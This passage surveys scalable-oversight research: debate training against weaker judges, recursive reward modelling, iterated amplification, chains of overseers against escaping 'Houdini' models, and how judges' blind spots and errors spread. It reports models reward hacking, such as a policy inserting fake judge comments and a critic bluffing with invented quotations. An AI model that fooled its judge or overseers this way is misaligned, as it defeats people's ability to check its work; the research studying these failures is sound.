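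The quality of the debaters also mattered. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024 a team led by Zachary Kenton tested weak judges with strong debaters on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. They found smaller and less consistent gains.

A few researchers did train debaters. Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) used questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater one to defend, so the debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. These experiments can test whether practice at debating helps a judge, but not whether Alice's own answers would improve, because she doesn't choose them.

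### Training with a critic and a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let Alice choose her answers and trained her on the result. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those in a difficult American high-school competition, and the judge could solve about 67% of them on its own. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

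Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a short criticism. Both could reason privately first, and the judge saw only the text they chose to show. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers compared this setup with training against the judge alone and with training on the correct answers. In the other two setups, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

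| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge after reading Bob's criticism | 4 | 74.7% | Stayed level |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | Stayed level |

The correct answers show how much better training could have gone with a reliable reward. Debate made up this share of the difference:

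(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The improvement behind this figure is only about two percentage points. The figure is also imprecise because the upper limit comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point lower, the same improvement would have made up 57% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate really has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

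The difference after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer with no correct answers to test against can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, training past the peak made the policy worse while its reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

The researchers tracked the judge's own performance with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth:

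MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.73. If it later accepts all 75 right answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.40, although its accuracy only falls from 90% to 80%. The measure therefore shows when a judge is getting worse at rejecting wrong answers, even if most answers are right.

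With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of her answers contained them. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer, Alice didn't impersonate the judge or Bob, and the judge kept working through the solutions. Alice still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

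A further test suggests why such tricks spread so easily. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the policy's mathematical skill generalized less well to unseen problems, but its ability to persuade the judge suffered much less. A trick that works on a judge tends to work on any question, while each new mathematics problem may need a different method. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do widespread damage.

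Two simpler remedies made the problem worse. When the judge was shown two of Alice's solutions and asked for the better one, Alice exploited the judge faster. Making Alice write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The incentive that makes Bob look for Alice's mistakes also rewards him for misleading the judge, and in the first experiments, adding a critic replaced one way of exploiting the judge with another. Bob's criticisms grew much longer, and because the judge tended to favor length, he soon won on almost every problem. According to the team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy then collapsed.

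The researchers contained this by limiting the text Bob showed the judge. They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. They did not restrict his private reasoning. All three limits gave similar results, and the reported benefits of debate come from runs with these limits. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy held up.

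Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also admit that the restriction has a drawback, since a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, and if Bob can't explain it, the judge may accept the proof.

Part of Bob's advantage comes from going second. He can adapt his argument to Alice's solution, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might make. Better instructions didn't help. One version of Bob's prompt described him as an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob instructed to make the strongest case against Alice.

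Within the word limits, some of the critic's objections were useful, such as when he pointed out steps that Alice had skipped and claims she hadn't justified. But he also complained about trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. He used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to reject solutions because of some catastrophic flaw.

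The researchers argue that an unscrupulous Bob is acceptable because he only has to make weak answers lose, and developers would discard him after training and keep only Alice's first answer. This supports using the method to train Alice, but it doesn't excuse criticisms that make good answers lose too. However, the same model played both roles, so the model that a developer would release as Alice has also been rewarded for bluffing as Bob. Nobody has established whether that habit carries over to its answers as Alice.

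Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, used a similar design, with mathematics problems and a judge weaker than the debaters. The result was less favorable for the judge. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious criticisms, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training.

These two findings can both hold because training responds to differences between scores. If the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, it is marking very badly, but Alice still earns more on average by being right. Her accuracy can therefore improve for a while as the judge gets worse. But the gap between the two acceptance rates keeps shrinking, and it disappears once Bob can get every answer rejected.

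Kenton and colleagues think task difficulty explains the difference between the studies. Wells and colleagues' policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, which were also easy to mark. Kenton's team believes this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. If Alice is usually right, a critic has few real errors to find and may earn rewards mainly by misleading the judge. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment has varied the difficulty of the problems while keeping the models and rules the same.

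### Weaker judges and an extra reply

A judge that can solve the problem itself needs Bob less. To test a judge that can't, Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Adding Bob made this weakened judge harder to exploit, and letting Alice reply to his criticism helped more, both in keeping the judge's MCC stable and in raising accuracy on unseen problems. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, but with the weakened judge it brought accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger one.

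This is encouraging for the idea that debate can make up for a weak judge, but the debates were poor. Against the weakened judge, Bob mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed. When Alice could reply, she used capital letters and accusations of her own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without the reply, perhaps because each side now answered the other's exaggerations.

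In another set of runs, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes wrote that she was supposed to get the problem wrong. Training soon overrode the instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy still rose to a similar level. The researchers note that an instruction in a prompt is a mild test. Behavior learned in earlier training might be harder to change.

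They also tested whether an honest Bob could win if the rewards favoured honesty. In one run, Bob marked Alice's solutions himself, was rewarded when he was right, and learned to do this well. In another, he was rewarded only when he persuaded the judge to reach the correct verdict, and he improved very slowly. The policy evidently could recognise errors, but the judge was either too inconsistent or too hard to sway for that ability to have much effect. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Irving and colleagues' central claim, since even a critic who could recognise a falsehood found it hard to refute before this judge.

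The theorems are about debates in which Alice and Bob narrow their disagreement until the judge has to settle only one small point. These experiments also don't test that narrowing, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Even if Bob showed that one step was wrong, the answer might still be right, and the judge would have to solve the problem to find out.

### What makes a critic useful

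Training Bob makes the process slower and more complicated, so it matters whether an untrained critic would do as well. The evidence conflicts. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates with a frozen critic did no better than training against the judge alone, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, reached a different result in 2026. They used best-of-n selection as a cheaper substitute for training. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, then had a weaker judge score the combinations. They imitated a trained Alice by choosing the solutions that scored best, and a trained Bob by choosing the criticisms that lowered the score most. Each question still took about 52,500 calls to the debating model, Claude Sonnet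 4.6, and cost around $500.

The main analysis covered 28 questions. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. A critic also helped on formal mathematical proofs. On visual puzzles, selection with the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Letting Alice reply helped further on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving her more room to think worked better than debate. Choosing Bob's strongest criticisms instead of random ones made no detectable difference on any of the three tasks.

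Arcadia Alignment warns that the sample was small and that its method might miss modest benefits from a better critic. Selection is also much weaker than training, because it can only choose among outputs the model already produces, one question at a time, while training can develop a trick that works on every question. An untrained critic and a frozen judge together amount to a larger frozen judge, and a policy that trains for long enough may learn which errors both miss. This could explain why a fixed critic looked adequate under selection but not under training, though no one has yet compared selection and training on the same tasks.

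Elasky and colleagues studied the narrower question of when a critic improves the judge's marking. They used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, and trained none of the models. In the comparison condition, Alice defended her solution without a critic. When there was a critic, it could agree or disagree with her. They measured marking by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones.

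| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
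| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | No clear change | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | No clear change | 67%, 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic must have a real advantage over the judge, and the judge must verify its claims. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule, especially since both conditions failed in the same two pairs.

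Where the critic helped, it lowered the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct solutions the judge rejected. Wrongly accepted solutions are the most harmful errors in training. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

These results and the runs on the weakened judge suggest a difficulty in overseeing very capable systems. The weaker the judge is compared with the debaters, the more it could learn from a good critic, but the less able it is to check the critic's claims. A judge that can't check them has to rely on how convincing they sound, and Bob learns to exploit this.

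### Objections that a program can check

Some objections can be checked without persuading a judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debate over computer code in which Bob claims that one of Alice's functions returns the wrong value for a particular input. A learned judge could read both sides' arguments, or a computer could run the function. If Bob's reward depended on the result of the run, he couldn't increase it with capital letters or invented quotations, and writing at length would give him no unfair advantage.

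Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a form of debate in which the rules of the game replace the judge. If Alice says a move is good, Bob shows a countermove, and they continue until the final score decides who was right. A beginner who couldn't assess any single move can still count the points. The trillion-number example similarly ends with a primality test, whose result neither side can change by arguing.

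Mathematical proofs could be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a program check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring such proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would help where their method is weak, because the method rejects unstable arguments such as long proofs.

External checks need a precise statement of what counts as correct, and people can get that statement wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on an existing set of programming problems, the transcripts showed that some official tests didn't match the written instructions, so they could accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones. A critic that reads the instructions can notice this kind of mistake, but rerunning the tests can't reveal it.

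Even with a perfect checker, Alice's reward would depend on Bob. The checker can confirm an error only if Bob finds an input that reveals it, so training could favor programs whose faults he tends to miss. But he could no longer win by bluffing, and as he got better at finding faults, Alice would stop being rewarded for some of those programs. Where no program can test a claim, as in most legal advice, a person or a learned judge must again decide.

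## Judges trained with the help of earlier judges

Debate helps a judge with one answer at a time. Two older proposals are meant to build better judges in rounds, using models trained on work that people can check to help evaluate work that people can't. Each round builds on the models from the last, so an early mistake can reach every later round.

In a 300-page report on whether a city should build a tram line, for example, a person could check a single claim against its source, but no one could check every claim at the speed that training requires. The two proposals differ in how they get from checking single claims to a verdict on the whole report.

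### Recursive reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed recursive reward modelling, which repeats the RLHF procedure on harder and harder tasks. From the second round on, the person who evaluates the new model's outputs has help from the model trained in the round before. For the tram report, three rounds might look like this:

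| Round | What the new model learns | How the person evaluates its work | What passes to the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To check one claim against its source | Reads the claim and the source unaided | The claim checker |
| 2 | To review a chapter | Compares the review with the claim checker's findings | The chapter reviewer |
| 3 | To write the whole report | Reads the chapter reviewer's assessments | The report writer, which could help to evaluate something larger |

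Errors can enter each round in two places, because the helper may mislead the person and the reward model may mispredict the person's verdicts.

The scheme depends on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues admit that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes, build the tram" is as hard as answering the question. They argue that the person can fix this by asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write.

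Some evidence supports the single step in which a model helps a person evaluate. Elasky and colleagues review earlier studies in which criticisms written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models also invented problems. In one of these studies, larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so a helper may not keep up with the next model.

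The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks the report's claims about disruption to shops during construction, training could push those claims in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

They compared a successful scheme to a proof by induction, in which the first model behaves as its user intends and each round preserves this property. The argument needs a limit on how much error can build up over the rounds, and they didn't establish one. They hoped that groups of models, or models trained to look for mistakes, could shrink errors from one round to the next.

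### Amplification by imitation and by reward

In *iterated amplification*, a person coordinates several copies of a model, and the model then learns from the team's output. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write the team as Amplify^H(X), where H is the person and X is the model.

At first, X answers at random, so the person can answer only questions that need no help, such as whether one passenger figure matches its source. X learns to copy those answers. The person can then ask copies of X about several figures and combine their replies into a verdict on a section. X learns to give that verdict without splitting the question. Next, the person asks copies of the improved X about sections to judge a chapter, and eventually about chapters to judge the report.

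The improved X passes to the next round. In practice, the process runs continuously, and a second model learns to imitate the person's part, so the person has to split far fewer questions. The team doesn't need to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than one.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version, in which X copies the team's answers, *imitative amplification*. Suppose the team concludes that the cost chapter leaves out maintenance, while X would have written that the chapter is thorough and that outside experts had confirmed it. Imitation training makes X more likely to give the team's conclusion, and the confident tone of X's own version earns no reward because no judge scores it.

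In reward-based amplification, X writes its own answer and is trained to increase its score from a reward function learned from the team. The invented experts could now raise that score. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would use a learned reward. The same incentive exists in recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues describe as amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

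The experiments used five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after many shuffles. A question about 40 shuffles splits into two questions about 20, and so on until each question is about a single shuffle. A short program split the questions in place of a person.

Amplification solved all five kinds of puzzle and was at most modestly slower than ordinary training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues point out that these results don't show whether people can split up messy real-world questions.

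### How a wrong answer spreads

Suppose a copy of X wrongly confirms that a forecast of 40,000 daily passengers matches its source. The copy that judges the section relies on this answer and approves the section. The copy that judges the revenue chapter then relies on that approval. The mistake reaches the final verdict even though no copy had any incentive to deceive another.

Imitation could also carry the mistake into the next round. X learns the team's verdict without the smaller questions behind it, so it may later approve a similar forecast in one step, with no separate answer about the source for anyone to check.

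In the shuffling puzzle, the team was slightly less accurate at each new depth than X had been one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. This loss probably stayed small because questions about a single shuffle always received the correct answer, and the program could return a question mark if the replies were inconsistent. With a tram report, even the smallest questions could be answered incorrectly.

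An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly errors could add up. Suppose the report has four chapters, each with four sections, and each section makes four claims. Judging it takes 64 verdicts on claims, 16 on sections, 4 on chapters and 1 on the whole report, or 85 altogether. Assume that each verdict is right 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that any error spoils the result. The chance of a correct result is then:

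0.99^85 ≈ 43%

| What the team judges | Verdicts needed | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| One section | 5 | 95% |
| One chapter | 21 | 81% |
| The report | 85 | 43% |
| Four such reports together | 341 | 3% |

This is pessimistic, since many errors wouldn't change the conclusion. Extra judges could also catch some of them. If three judges with independent errors vote on each question, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

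3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Voting raises the chance of a correct result for the whole report from 43% to about 97%. But if half of each judge's errors are shared by all three, voting can't remove those. The majority is then wrong about 0.5% of the time, and the chance of a correct result is only about 65%. If the judges share all their errors, it falls back to 43%.

Errors can also be shared across questions. Suppose 1% of reports contain something that makes all 85 verdicts wrong, while every other report gets 85 correct verdicts. The final verdict is then right 99% of the time, much more often than if the errors were independent. But a policy trained against this judge could learn to write more of the reports that fool it, and the judge's accuracy would then fall below 99%.

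### Estimates of oversight over several steps

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well a chain of models could oversee a much stronger one. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. The paper treats single steps as games between the overseer, called the *Guard*, and a *Houdini*, which tries to get past it.

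They rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Each model had one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. The researchers measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role changed with general ability.

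Dividing the oversight into steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. In an invented game, suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the Houdini is 400 points stronger in general ability, the Guard has an even chance of winning. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four equal steps, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

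Engels and colleagues chose the best number of steps for each of their games. The table gives their estimates for a target model 400 points stronger in general ability than the first Guard.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | As the judge, pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite sides | 51.7% |
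| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The estimates generally fall further as the target gets stronger. Debate levels off near 50%, the rate a judge would get by choosing a side at random. Elasky and colleagues note that debate had the highest success rate of the four games, but much of that lead comes from the chance of guessing correctly, which is almost zero in the other games.

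Which role gained more from general ability depended on the game. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters had no overall advantage, as expected when debaters argue against each other. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than auditors. Stronger attackers more often wrote hidden faults that worked, but these were no harder to notice than weaker attackers' were.

These figures are calculated from single games. Engels and colleagues didn't run a chain of overseers or train one model under another's supervision, and they prompted the Houdinis to misbehave. They multiplied the success rates of the steps as if the steps were independent, and assumed that the fitted lines continue for stronger models. They acknowledge that real steps might depend on each other in ways that increase or reduce errors. The figures are therefore more useful for showing how a chain can fail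 than for predicting how often a real one would.

### Blind spots that pass from a judge to a model

How dangerous errors in a chain of judges are depends on what a model learns from its judge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this for a single generation. They trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" half a point, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

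Training against a lenient judge led the models to answer every question, so the researchers raised the pass mark until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. Llama-3.1-8B answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being correct, below the pass mark of about 98%.

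After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously known when asked questions it hadn't been trained on. It still answered almost all questions about the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had changed its willingness to answer much more than its knowledge.

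To test whether those few verdicts were responsible, the researchers copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 former capitals. With the same pass rate as a correct answer key, Llama refused 5% of unseen former capitals when all 12 training answers were accepted and 90% when all were rejected. With the strict 35% pass rate and a different judge's rejections, refusals rose from 31% to 97%, and rejecting four of the 12 answers was enough to reach 85%.

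The judges' strictness explains part of the loss. The researchers also trained models with a correct answer key, adding random rejections until the models abstained as often as those trained by the judges. Llama lost 50% of the former capitals with this key, compared with 89% to 98% with the judges, which accepted a smaller share of correct answers about former states than about present-day ones.

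The trained model could also distinguish more sharply than its judge between former and present-day states. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The model trained with this judge refused 89% of the questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

Errors about individual answers hardly spread to new questions. A judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Correct knowledge didn't spread much either. Graders that had the right answers improved the models' accuracy on new questions by about one percentage point. The form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers made the models' answers to new questions longer.

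One can infer from these results that recursive schemes would mainly pass on errors that follow a pattern. A judge that misreads one figure in one tram report may do little lasting harm, but a judge that rates every unusually formatted report as less trustworthy could teach the next model to avoid unusual formats. The problem would grow if each generation exaggerated the previous one's bias.

But Yue and Vance didn't use their trained models as judges. A model that refuses to name a capital might still recognise the right answer when another model gives it, especially since the trained models retained most of the knowledge. They also studied only short factual answers, and their one attempt to find the effect in a different refusal task was inconclusive.

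### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several judges might catch such a blind spot if they didn't share it. Yue and Vance compared four judges from different companies and institutes. When one of them rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, with the same strict pass rate, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former capitals. The two models trained on that vote refused to answer 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals they had known.

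The way the researchers set the pass mark probably increased this agreement, because every judge had to reject a large share of the answers. But the wrong answers in Zhou's experiments also fooled judges from different model families, so the overlap isn't limited to strict judges or to wrongful rejections. Yue and Vance cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that models from different developers were making increasingly similar mistakes.

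This matters because, in the calculation for the tram report, voting helped much less when the judges shared half of their errors. Judges in a recursive scheme may share more than half. Amplification uses copies of one model, and Leike and colleagues suggest that the models in recursive reward modelling could share parameters or be copies of each other. None of the experiments covered here measured how the overlap changes over several generations.

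### Judges that face newer models

A judge must also evaluate answers from models more capable than those whose answers it was trained on. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this without training any policy against the judges. They divided existing models into a weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of difficult mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

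Judges trained on the weaker group's answers lost 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points of accuracy on the stronger group's answers, with a drop in all nine combinations of judge and training method. Nobody had optimised the new answers to fool these judges, so the loss came from the change of models alone. In a real training run, reward hacking could add to it.

Training new judges on the stronger group's answers helped in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and these judges remained fairly good at marking the weaker group's answers. Developers may not need to train a judge from scratch each time. When Singh and colleagues trained the old judges further on the newer answers, two of the three became about as accurate on those answers as judges trained on them from the beginning.

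Judges were also less accurate on questions they hadn't trained on than on new answers to familiar questions, by 2.1 to 10.2 points in 17 of 18 comparisons. A recursive scheme would change both the models and the questions, since each round moves to a harder task. Similar losses may recur at every round, but that is an inference, because the experiment covered only one change of generation.

Singh and colleagues could retrain their judges because they could check the new solutions against the problems' known answers. For a tram report, a person helped by earlier models would have to provide the new labels. If those models misjudge the new reports, retraining could teach the next judge the same mistakes.

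## Correcting the judge and limiting the pressure on it

Developers can correct a judge during training as the policy learns its weaknesses, or limit how much the policy gains from the judge's errors. How much effort this deserves depends on whether an easily fooled judge makes training dangerous or only more expensive.

### Whether a weak judge costs labels or safety

In 2023 a critic of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* agreed that a policy will exploit its judge's errors, but argued that this only makes training more expensive, because in RLHF people can keep labelling new answers from the policy as it trains. Once the policy starts to use a trick, people see it in the new answers and mark it down, and the developer refits the reward model to the new labels.

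On this view, the judge has to be roughly right only about the answers the current policy writes, and only until the next labels arrive. A judge that is easy to fool needs new labels more often, so the problem is one of *sample efficiency*, meaning how much a model learns from each label. The critic expected sample efficiency to keep improving as models grew, and applied the same reasoning to recursive oversight and debate.

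One of the essay's authors conceded part of this. In ordinary RLHF with repeated labelling, the worst outcome is probably a policy that moves from one trick to the next and never becomes useful, which is wasteful but not very dangerous. The author still worried that the policy might find tricks faster than people could label them, and that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might do lasting harm.

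The number of human labels needed depends on how well the judge generalises from each correction. Suppose a judge can be fooled by any combination of 20 features of style. If each correction teaches it to ignore one feature, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction fixes only the exact combination that people saw, the judge could need about a million, because there are 2^20 combinations. In the second case, using the judge saves almost no human effort compared with having people grade the policy directly.

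The worry about lasting harm is harder to assess. A period of bad rewards might give the model a tendency to work against its developers. Later corrections might remove that tendency, or they might teach the model to hide it better. The critic thought that occasional exploitation would have little effect on how a model generalises. The critic also argued that such failures would appear early, while models were still weak, and that companies would have commercial reasons to fix them.

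Yue and Vance's experiments partly support the worry. Wrong verdicts on about a dozen former capitals led a model to refuse nearly all questions of that kind, so a few bad rewards can affect behavior well beyond the questions they were given for. But refusing to name a capital is a mild fault, and the experiments don't show whether correct labels would have reversed it. A direct test would compare a policy that had exploited its judge and then been corrected with one that had received accurate rewards from the start.

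### How well fresh labels repair a judge

Labelling a random sample of the policy's latest answers finds common flaws first. If 4% of answers contain a flawed pattern, a sample of 100 will include about four examples. If only 0.1% contain it, the sample has a 90% chance of including none. This favors the critic's argument, because the rare pattern also earns few rewards and so spreads slowly, and people can catch it later, when the policy uses it more.

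A developer may have little time to correct the judge. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern that earned 6.5 rewards per step would take off at about step 40, roughly 38 minutes into training. One person who spends 45 seconds on each answer needs 75 minutes to label 100. The developer can pause training until the labels are ready, so slow labelling doesn't have to lead to exploitation. But pausing is expensive, and the essay's author expected developers to collect as few labels during training as they could.

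The author also expected the demand for labels to grow. Much of RLHF brings out abilities a model already has from earlier training, which takes relatively few steps. Teaching a model to do something better than any person in its training data would take many more steps, and each step gives the policy another chance to find an error in the judge.

The prover-verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues come close to testing repeated repair of a judge. Retraining on earlier provers' solutions soon made one size of verifier more robust. A smaller verifier became more robust only after several rounds, and one as large as the prover didn't improve. Retraining also helped the judges that Singh and colleagues studied, though no policy was being trained to fool them.

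Other evidence on repair is less encouraging. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another within 10 or 20 more steps. FAR.AI notes that language reward models often still give high scores to gibberish even after developers update them with new data. Repair can work, but some judges need many more rounds of it than others.

### When people cannot supply the labels

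The critic stated openly that the argument holds only if people can recognise a bad answer when they see it. They usually can for a short mathematics solution, but the person labelling the 300-page report on a tram line relies on AI assistance. If the assistant overlooks an invented expert, the person approves the report, and the judge learns from the new label to approve others like it.

More labels don't fix errors that the labelers make consistently. Suppose a person with an assistant approves 30% of reports that contain a certain hidden flaw, but only 25% of sound reports, because those look less impressive. With enough labels, the judge will learn both rates accurately, and the policy trained against it will learn to include the flaw. FAR.AI similarly argues that scalable oversight can protect a person from a trick that the assistant notices, but not from one that fools them both.

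This could have happened in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Their gold judge also mistakenly gave high scores to the policy's self-praising refusals, so using its labels to correct the smaller judges would have reinforced the error.

The essay's author suggested a way the critic might still be right. A judge could learn to imitate a person on the questions the person can answer, and to reply "I don't know" to everything else, including inputs designed to fool it. The oversight process would then work on the unanswered questions. For example, if the judge didn't know whether the revenue chapter was sound, the process could split the chapter into claims small enough to check.

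This requires less of the judge than full robustness, because it only has to detect that an answer is unusual, not determine whether it is right. The author still considered it a hard problem, because researchers were far from detecting adversarial inputs reliably. The errors in Wang's experiments would be especially hard to catch this way, because fluent solutions with one wrong sum don't look unusual.

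The developer also has to decide how much reward the policy gets when the judge answers "I don't know". Suppose a rejected answer earns 0, an accepted one earns 1, and the judge accepts 20% of the policy's honest attempts, so that they earn 0.2 on average. If "I don't know" earns 0.5, the policy gets more reward by writing things the judge can't assess. If it earns 0, training steers the policy away from any work that is hard to check, including good work.

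### Rolling the policy back

Fresh labels correct the judge, but the policy keeps whatever it learned from the old judge's mistakes. The same author proposed a procedure to avoid this:

1. Save a copy of the policy and train it for a while against the current judge.
2. Have people label the answers it now gives.
3. Refit the judge to those labels.
4. Return the policy to the saved copy and train it again with the corrected judge.

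The developer can repeat the cycle until people are satisfied with the answers, and only then move on to the next stretch of training. The first attempt reveals the judge's errors, and the developer throws away the policy that exploited them. If the worry about lasting harm is justified, this is an advantage over ordinary RLHF, because the final policy never trains on rewards that people have found to be wrong.

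The procedure repeats work. If a 300-step run is split into six stretches and each needs three attempts, the developer has to run 900 steps of training and 18 rounds of labelling. The author proposed measuring how much slower the procedure is than ordinary RLHF, to estimate how much extra work a judge's lack of robustness causes, but reported no experiment.

Rolling back training removes only the effects of errors that somebody noticed. Repeating a stretch of training until people approve also favors policies whose faults those people miss, so the procedure depends on human judgment at least as much as ordinary labelling does.

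### Keeping the policy near its starting point

A KL penalty gives people more time to find a judge's errors, because it limits how far the policy can move before the next labels arrive. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the judge's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The protection therefore depends on how common a bad answer is at the start and how much the judge overrates it.

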